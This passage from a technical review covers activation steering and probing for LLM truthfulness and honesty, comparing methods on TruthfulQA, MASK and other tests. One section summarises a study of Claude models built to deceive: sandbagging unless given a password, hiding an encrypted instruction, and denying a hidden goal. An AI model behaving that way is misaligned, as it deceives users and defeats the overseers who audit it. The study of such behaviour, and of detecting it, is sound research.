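Several methods from 2026 aim to adapt the steering without running the model several times. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the attention-head activations that ITI uses, but sorts the true examples and the false examples into equal numbers of clusters. It pairs each false cluster with a true one, choosing the pairing whose directions are most alike, which gives several steering directions for each head. As the model writes, a rule selects one of these directions based on the current activation.

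Suppose the false examples form clusters at (0, 0) and (0, 6), and the true ones at (2, 2) and (2, 4). Adding the overall difference of means, (2, 0), would move the false clusters to (2, 0) and (2, 6), which match neither true cluster. Adding (2, 2) to the first false cluster and (2, −2) to the second would move each onto a true one.

The table gives truthful-and-informative scores on TruthfulQA for the IDEEA variant that picks the direction most aligned with the current activation. SEA is an older method that edits activations with fixed projections instead of adding a vector.

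| Model | No steering | ITI | CAA | SEA | IDEEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.757 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.294 | 0.271 | 0.572 |

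The average improvement over the unsteered model was 34.2% for IDEEA, 17.4% for SEA, 16.2% for ITI and 10.8% for CAA. But IDEEA's lead depends on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, whose score it doubled. Without that model, the averages are about 20% for IDEEA and 21% for SEA. IDEEA's main advantage is that it is the only method in the table that improved all six models.

Results for Llama 2 7B show why a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness is needed. ITI raised the model's truthfulness from 93.7% to 95.7%, but uninformative answers also rose, from 37.0% to 45.1%. The IDEEA researchers attribute the increase to refusals, but refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers, so the increase must have come from other uninformative answers. With IDEEA, only 15.2% of answers were uninformative.

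Quadratic steering adapts the push without clusters. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, train a probe that includes products of pairs of numbers in the activation x:

f(x) = xᵀWx + wᵀx + b

They then push the activation in the direction that raises this score fastest:

x' = x + α(2Wx + w)

If W is zero, the push is the same for every input, as in ordinary steering. If W is non-zero, the push depends on the activation. For example, the probe f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ gives a push of α(1 + x₂, x₁). With α = 1, the activation (0, 1) gets a push of (2, 0), while (0, −2) gets a push in the opposite direction, (−1, 0). Zhu and Khalili prove that no smooth probe more complex than a quadratic gives a push of this simple form. A developer can often fold such a push into the model's existing weights, but the folding is not exact when the push applies directly to the residual stream.

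On TruthfulQA, quadratic steering gave Llama-2-7B a combined score of 20.4%, compared with 13.3% for a linear probe's direction, 18.8% for the difference of means and 19.3% for the best of four rival methods. For Gemma-3-12B, the score was 20.7%, compared with 16.0% to 17.6% for the rivals. Replacing the changing push in Llama with its average over the training data lowered the score to 13.5%, so varying the push seems to matter. The comparison doesn't include an unsteered model, so it doesn't show how much any of the methods helped.

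*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses control theory to choose how to change the model's activations. It reports that steered Llama-3-8B had a combined score about 17% above the unsteered model's, and that more than 96% of its answers were informative.

The main TruthfulQA comparisons for IDEEA and WAQS compare steering only with other steering methods and leave out prompting, the most obvious alternative. In a separate IDEEA test on sharing money, a system prompt that explained how to decide changed Llama 3 8B's choices more than any steering method did. Kurzeja and a coauthor trained steering vectors that raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% in the first versions of Google's Gemini 1.5. In the next versions, prompting had improved so much that steering no longer beat it, and they ended the project. They also doubt that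 TruthfulQA measures factual accuracy.

### Accuracy and honesty

A higher TruthfulQA score does not show that a model has become more honest. Honesty steering should correct only the false statements that the model doesn't believe. If a model believes that humans have exactly five senses, making it more honest should make it say so.

*Representation Engineering* attributes most of the low scores on TruthfulQA to dishonesty, but the accuracy gap it reports is weak evidence for this. LLaMA-2-Chat 70B had a standard MC1 accuracy of 29.9%, while using a direction read from its activations to choose answers gave 69.8%. MC1 measures which answer is the most probable text, and a popular misconception can be very probable. When the researchers asked the same model to rate how truthful each answer was, its accuracy rose to 59.2% without steering, so much of the gap came from how they asked.

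MASK is a better test of honesty because it compares a model's statements under pressure with what it says in neutral conditions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK scenarios that include concealing well-known facts, inventing statistics, continuing a draft that contains falsehoods and repeating an earlier lie. Ren and colleagues found that representation engineering could improve honesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B was honest in 53.6% of cases without steering and in 75.5% to 81.2% with three steering methods, using strengths chosen in other experiments. The gains were largest when the model was concealing a known fact or one stated in its prompt, and smaller for statistics.

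Steering has the best chance of working in these cases, because the model clearly has the right answer. But they involve explicit pressure in the prompt, so they don't show whether steering would expose a lie that came from training.

### A comparison on dishonest Claude models

The broadest comparison of steering with simpler methods comes from Anthropic. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, used five settings in which older Claude models are dishonest:

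| Setting | Model | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Picks wrong answers when the user seems to intend harm |
| MASK | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Makes false statements that its assigned role encourages |
| Password lock | Fine-tuned Sonnet 3.7 | Does worse at maths unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret constraint | Fine-tuned Sonnet 3.7 | Follows an encrypted instruction but denies knowing about it |
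| Auditing game | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 | Pursues a hidden goal but denies having it |

The researchers did not let any method use labels or examples from these settings, which imitates the situation of a developer who can't check whether a model is telling the truth. This restriction also helps separate honesty from accuracy, because a method that has never seen the encrypted instruction or the correct answers can't teach them to the model. A more truthful reply therefore has to draw on what the model already knows. The password lock is a less clear case of lying, because the model may not realise that its answers are wrong.

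Their most successful method was honesty fine-tuning. They generated system prompts that told a model to deceive users, for example by playing down faults in a car's brakes, and paired them with honest replies. In half of the data, the model admits to a deceptive instruction when the user asks about its goals, and in the other half it gives a dishonest answer and then confesses. Training on these examples raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that described a special "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as code, had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement was not simply a result of further training erasing the models' learned lying.

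The results varied between settings. The best combination reached honesty rates near or above 80% on MASK, harm pressure and the secret constraint. The auditing game was much harder, with 36% after honesty fine-tuning and 10% with prompting. Asking several times can close much of that gap. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of being honest, the chance of at least one honest reply in four is

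1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

Wang and colleagues found that four prompted replies were about as useful for auditing this model as one reply from the fine-tuned version, provided the auditor can check any confession the model makes.

Steering made the models somewhat more honest, but less so than the best prompts and fine-tuning did. The researchers built the vector from a single contrast pair, in which a model with a harmful system prompt either confesses to harmful goals or denies them. They took the difference in activations at the last token in a middle layer and tried strengths between 1 and 2. Adding random noise to the activations instead of the vector helped only with the password lock. They also steered the model toward dishonesty during honesty fine-tuning and then removed the vector, hoping the model would have learned to compensate, but this did not beat prompting either.

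Wang and colleagues steered with only one pair and one layer, while Panickssery and colleagues averaged hundreds of pairs to reduce noise in the vector and searched every layer. Wang and colleagues' results therefore show that a quick attempt at steering does worse than good prompting and fine-tuning, but not how well a carefully tuned vector would do.

Wang and colleagues also tested the modified models as lie detectors, by showing each one a transcript and asking whether it contained false statements:

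| Model that judges the transcript | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original model, simply asked | 0.82 |
| Original model with examples of honest replies in its prompt | 0.82 |
| Model with honesty fine-tuning and an honesty prompt | 0.88 |
| Steered model | 0.54 |

Simply asking the models worked well, even though three of them had learned to conceal something. Training them to lie had not taught them to defend those lies when judging a transcript in a separate conversation. The steered model performed close to chance. One possible reason is that a vector made from a confession makes a model more likely to admit fault whatever the transcript contains, though this is speculation.

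Truth probes did poorly too. The researchers trained instruction-pair probes on Claude Haiku 3.5 and tested them on role-played lies, following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. With the configuration most similar to the original, the AUROC was 0.696, compared with 0.964 for the original probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Using only the last token raised it to at most 0.816. After poor results on MASK and the auditing game, the researchers dropped truth probes without testing them in the other three settings.

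Simple methods also reduced a different kind of dishonesty, which appears when models are asked about censored subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports tests on three large Chinese models whose honesty scores on these subjects were below 30%. Two techniques that need no access to a model's internals made all three notably more honest.

Wang and colleagues think probing and steering may still be useful for audits. Both have already helped in audits of leading models, and honesty may be harder to probe or steer than most other properties. There are also many kinds of lie, and the researchers had looked for one method that worked on all of them. When they looked for something narrower, they found a feature in Haiku 3.5's activations that represents a correct multiple-choice answer. A detector built on this feature was perfectly accurate in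 the harm-pressure setting, where it outperformed all their general methods.

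## Predicting when steering will fail

Most steering results are averages, and an average can improve while many individual answers get worse. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition (CAA) on a wide range of behaviours and found that a vector could have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on a large share of inputs.

Suppose a researcher measures the margin, which is the model's score for an honest answer minus its score for a dishonest one. Steering raises the margin by 2 on six inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other four. The average change is (6×2 − 4×1)/10 = +0.8, but the margin fell on 40% of the inputs. Accuracy can also fall. If the margin started at −3 on the six inputs and +0.5 on the four, it ends at −1 and −0.5. The model gave the honest answer on four inputs before steering and gives it on none afterward.

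### Agreement among the training pairs

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the training activations that predict this problem. Braun tested CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat, now an old model, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Braun built each vector from 250 contrast pairs and tested it on 500 other questions.

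Steering lowered the margin for the target answer on about a third of all inputs, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. We would expect 50% from a vector with no consistent effect. The count includes very small decreases, so it does not show how many answers steering spoiled.

One predictor of reliability was how closely the pairs' activation differences aligned in direction. For each pair, Braun subtracted the negative example's activation from the positive one's, then measured the cosine between this difference and the steering vector, which is the average of all the differences. Suppose two pairs have differences of (3, 4) and (3, −4). Their average is (3, 0), and its cosine with each difference is 0.6. Adding (3, 0) to each negative example's activation moves it partway to its positive counterpart but leaves it 4 units away.

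Disagreement also makes the vector shorter, because the conflicting parts cancel. Here each difference has length 5 and the vector has length 3, so the ratio of the two is 5/3, or about 1.67. This ratio was around 2 in Braun's most steerable datasets and above 4 in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with the vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable ones.

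The other predictor was how far apart the positive and negative activations were along the steering vector, relative to their spread. Both predictors correlated significantly with the average effect of steering and with the share of inputs on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

A trained classifier is less useful for this check. Even in datasets that were hard to steer, Braun found other directions that separated the two classes with little or no overlap, though the gap between the classes was narrower in those datasets. This is unsurprising because Braun had 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and a linear classifier can usually separate 1,000 points in that many dimensions, however they are split into two groups.

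Braun considers several causes of unreliable steering:

- A fixed shift may be too simple for the behaviour. The disagreement between pairs supports this explanation, because no single vector can match differences that point in many directions.
- The strength may suit some inputs and not others. Braun judges this not to be the main cause, because the lengths of the differences varied by about the same relative amount in steerable and unsteerable datasets. This evidence is indirect, since those lengths may not match the push that a new input needs.
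- The vector may be entangled with other features, so that adding it changes several properties at once. Braun proposes this explanation but does not test it.

The evidence for the first cause is a correlation in one model, and pairs could also disagree because a dataset groups several behaviours under one name. Tan and colleagues found that the same behaviours tended to be steerable in Llama 2 and a Qwen model, which suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour than on the model.

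Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven prompt formats, some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For the same behaviour, the cosine similarity between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. But the vectors tended to work on the same datasets, and with every format, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of inputs.

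Adding instructions also made the training pairs agree much more closely, but it did not make steering more reliable. This is probably because every pair then contains the same two instructions, so the differences share a component that has little to do with the behaviour. Agreement scores are therefore comparable only between datasets with the same prompt format.

### Predicting which layer will work

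A steering vector can fail at one layer and succeed at another. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a way to choose the layer without steering at each one. The method uses the logit lens, which turns an earlier layer's activation into token scores using the final normalisation step and output matrix that the model normally applies to its last layer. A layer's linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which the highest-scoring token is the correct answer. If the top token is correct on 30 of 100 prompts at layer 20, that layer's linear accessibility is 0.30.

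Billa compared this measure with the effect of difference-of-means vectors that pushed a model toward one particular answer, such as "Spanish" in questions about countries. In Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation across layers between accessibility and the rise in the answer's probability was 0.72 to 0.87 for five kinds of question, partly because both increase with depth. When Billa controlled for layer number, the correlation over all five kinds was 0.51.

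Picking the layer with the highest accessibility gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of the five kinds. For geography, that layer was the last one, where steering did almost nothing. Excluding the last layer fixed this.

Accessibility also helps predict which concepts a researcher can steer at all. In five models, a concept's highest accessibility at any layer correlated with its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across about two dozen concepts with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia. Concepts that scored near zero on both measures inflate these correlations. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

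Billa suggests not steering a concept whose accessibility never reaches 0.05 and treating anything above 0.1 as promising, but these thresholds have exceptions. Accessibility for even and odd numbers reached 0.27 in Gemma, yet steering toward "odd" changed that word's probability by less than 0.01. When Billa passed the steering vector through the output matrix, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than "odd".

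Billa also grouped the prompts where steering failed to produce the target answer. The shares in the table are ranges across three kinds of question.

| Failure type | Share of failed prompts | What distinguishes it | Billa's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation points away from the steering vector | The model lacks the relevant knowledge |
| Looks like a success | 10–35% | The measurements match those of successful prompts | The right token is in second to fifth place |
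| Chaotic | 10–27% | Small random changes have large effects on the output | The layer is unstable, so a nearby one may work better |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Small changes have very little effect | The model hardly processes the prompt |

An algorithm found these groups using five measurements per prompt, and the groups were only moderately distinct. The interpretations of the groups are plausible, but Billa did not test them separately.

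All of these questions have one-token answers, so the results may not apply to truthfulness, which can't be expressed by a single token. In Gemma, the middle layer had zero accessibility for factual questions, and steering there had no effect. But Panickssery and colleagues got their best results for broader behaviours near the middle of Llama 2. A vector for a broad behaviour may work by changing what later layers compute, without favouring any particular token, so zero accessibility in a middle layer is a poor reason to reject a truthfulness vector.

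### When the best probe is a poor steering vector

Billa also trained logistic regression probes at every layer. They were more than 93% accurate even at the first layers, where steering had no effect. For questions that continue a sequence, such as the months of the year, steering at the probe's most accurate layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

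A similar gap exists between directions within one layer. Sadeghi and Becker studied it with a family of directions that runs from a good probe to the difference of means:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the probe can correct for irrelevant variation, but with a very large λ, its direction is essentially the difference of means. In the earlier two-dimensional example with correlated numbers, the probe's direction is (1, −0.8) for λ = 0, (1, −0.4) for λ = 1 and about (1, −0.07) for λ = 10.

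A direction could look better at steering just because it disturbs the model more, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same side effect. They measured this on neutral sentences with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities before steering (p) and after it (q):

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing, and about 0.09 if it changes the probabilities of two equally likely tokens to 70% and 30%.

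The experiments covered truthfulness, using TruthfulQA, and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For both concepts, probing worked best when λ was about the average variance within a class, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference of means scored 0.60 to 0.89 as a probe. Steering worked best when λ was at least ten times that variance. For truthfulness, no direction in the family clearly beat the difference of means.

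For sentiment, steering along an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% larger effect than steering along the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering test used matching texts. The main finding, that the best range for steering is at least as close to the difference of means as the best range for probing, was more stable and held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

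A direction can also detect a concept well but steer the model away from it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports such directions in the attention heads of three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In a Qwen model, for example, one head's difference of means detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding it made the model choose fewer of them, and adding more of it reduced the number further.

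For example, suppose two heads, a and b, each output a value that is 1 higher for true statements than for false ones, and later layers compute the model's score for "true" as 3a − b. Either head can be used to detect truth, but adding 1 to a raises the score by 3, while adding 1 to b lowers it by 1. A steering vector that increases b differs from the unreliable ones Braun studied because it consistently lowers the score, so the researcher can fix it by reversing its sign.

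Torop and colleagues selected three inverted vectors for each of five concepts in each model, so their experiment shows that inversion occurs but not how common it is. They find the right sign without generating text by steering one head and recording how later heads that also detect the concept respond. If those heads shift toward their readings for texts without the concept, the sign needs reversing. This rule classified 81% of 90 selected vectors correctly.

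They then corrected the signs in inference-time intervention (ITI), the method of Li and colleagues that steers the heads with the most accurate probes. The correction improved 27 of 30 results. These are the truthfulness scores for Gemma 3 12B on TruthfulQA, where the unsteered model scored 0.71:

| Method | Steering toward truthfulness | Steering away from it |
|---|---|---|
| ITI | 0.71 | 0.75 |
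| ITI with corrected signs | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Without the correction, steering toward truthfulness did not improve the truthfulness score, and steering away from it raised the score slightly. The score measures only truthfulness, so some of the improvement could come from vaguer answers.

### Whether the vectors track likely answers

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a more radical explanation for the gap, arguing that these directions follow the probabilities of the model's own answers and do not represent truth. An answer basin is the set of all continuations that give the same answer. If a model writes "Paris" with probability 0.3, "It is Paris" with 0.2 and "The answer is Paris" with 0.1, the basin for Paris has a total probability, or mass, of 0.6. On this account, a truth probe works because the correct answer usually has the larger mass.

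Yu and colleagues trained probes to score correct answers above wrong ones, using four Qwen and Gemma models and questions about science, social bias and safety. The correct answers in the training pairs were more probable than the wrong ones in one condition and less probable in the other. The labels and test questions stayed the same. Probes trained on pairs with more probable correct answers chose correct answers more often than a simple rule based on the average log probability of each answer's tokens, while probes trained on the other pairs did worse than the rule.

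This result shows that probability strongly influences the probes. The activations could also hold a weaker signal for correctness that the probability signal outweighs, as in the earlier calculation for Lu's probes.

In a more informative experiment, Yu and colleagues trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which was more probable. The training data contained no correct answers, but the probes still beat the simple rule at choosing correct answers on the science and safety questions. So a probe can score highly at choosing correct answers without a truth direction.

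The steering results follow the same pattern. In a small Gemma model, a fixed vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong.

Some results from other researchers also suggest that the effect of steering depends heavily on how confident the model is in its answer. When Ying and colleagues steered toward truth, the effect was larger on questions the model already tended to get right. Sadeghi and Becker built a vector for "unknown" from questions the models could not answer. Steering with it turned 18% to 44% of uncertain wrong answers into admissions of not knowing, but only 2% to 5% of confident ones. It also corrected very few errors, even on questions where the model sometimes gave the right answer when sampled.

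The starting probabilities of the answers can't fully explain how steering behaves. For the same concept, model and questions, Torop and colleagues found regular vectors that raised the concept and inverted vectors that lowered it. The starting probabilities were identical for both, so the way later layers use each head must matter too.

Probes can also separate the truth from the likely answer in at least one setting. In Jayabahu's ally and rival game, a probe trained on both kinds of user read the true value perfectly, even when the user was a rival and the model gave the true answer almost no probability. But the probe may just have been reading a copy of the prompt.

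It is also hard to distinguish a model's most probable answer from its belief, because the answer it gives consistently under neutral questioning is usually the most probable one. Yu and colleagues' experiments best support the conclusion that probes and vectors built from ordinary question-answer data mostly follow the model's preferred answer, much as Lu's probes followed the model's own judgement. Their evidence does not support the stronger claim in their subtitle, "We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts".

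### Control vectors and side effects

Adding almost any vector changes a model's output, so researchers need to compare a steered model with one given an arbitrary vector of similar size, as well as with an unsteered model. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) proposes a set of controls for this and tests them on a CAA vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong.

They matched the controls by KL divergence on unrelated text, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. At the same side effect, the real vector raised the margin for the correct answer by 4.23 on average. They compared it with 320 vectors of each of three kinds:

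| Control vectors | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Controls that beat the real vector | Controls with a cosine above 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Real pair differences with random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The random directions averaged 26.5% of the real vector's effect, so about a quarter of the apparent success required no information about the behaviour. The real vector clearly beat the first two kinds of control, but the comparison with the third did not meet the strict significance threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance.

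The third control is harder to outperform partly because it often recreates the real vector. Suppose the differences for three pairs are all close to (1, 0). If they are given signs of +, + and −, their average is close to (1/3, 0), which points in the same direction and has the same effect once the researcher rescales it. All four controls that outperformed the real vector had a cosine above 0.8 with it. Doing worse than such a control does not show that steering failed. Researchers using this control should report how similar the controls are to the real vector, especially because this overlap is more likely when the pairs agree closely, which Braun found to be a good sign for steering.

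Vectors with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real steering vector still had 73% of its effect. So if a steering vector outperforms random directions, that shows its direction matters, but not that it is the only direction that would work. These measurements come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

The average also hid some large failures. Steering lowered the margin by 1.5 or more on seven of the 128 test questions. On this measure of the worst cases, the real vector was not significantly better than any of the controls.

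Luo and colleagues then checked whether the vectors corrected errors or just made models disagree. For each of 64 science facts, they wrote one prompt from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right. They tested Qwen and a DeepSeek model, each with two ways of scoring answers. Steering helped in all four combinations of model and scoring method when the user was wrong. In every combination except Qwen with one of the scoring methods, it also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right, which suggests that steering made the models more likely to contradict users in general.

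Scores on fixed answers were a poor guide to what the steered models wrote. According to human raters, steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong, without reducing its accuracy with users who were right. For Qwen, the gain was under 2 points. An automatic judge was not a good substitute for the human raters because it failed the accuracy check that Luo and colleagues had set.

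Steering can also change behaviour that the researcher did not intend to change. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering toward traits unrelated to safety can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and sometimes strengthen it.

### Checks before trusting a steering result

The following checks draw on these experiments. Nobody has tested them together as a procedure.

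1. Measure how well the training pairs agree and how far apart the classes are along the vector. Poor agreement suggests that one fixed shift will not suit many inputs.
2. Try both signs at several layers on validation questions, and don't assume that the layer or direction with the best probe will steer best.
3. Choose the strength using unrelated text, and keep the side effect the same for every vector in the comparison.
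4. Compare the vector with many random ones, and with a good prompt.
5. Report the share of inputs that got worse, and give separate results for questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly before steering.
6. Include mirrored cases, such as users who are right as well as users who are wrong.
7. Test written answers on new data, and repeat the model's ordinary safety tests with steering switched on.

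Here is an invented example of the fourth and fifth checks, with 100 questions of which the unsteered model answers 60 correctly:

| Vector | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth vector | 12 | 5 | 67% |
| Average random vector | 7 | 2 | 65% |

Only 2 of the 7 percentage points that the truth vector appears to add can be attributed to its direction, because random vectors with the same side effect add 5. The truth vector also makes more than twice as many correct answers wrong as the random vectors do.
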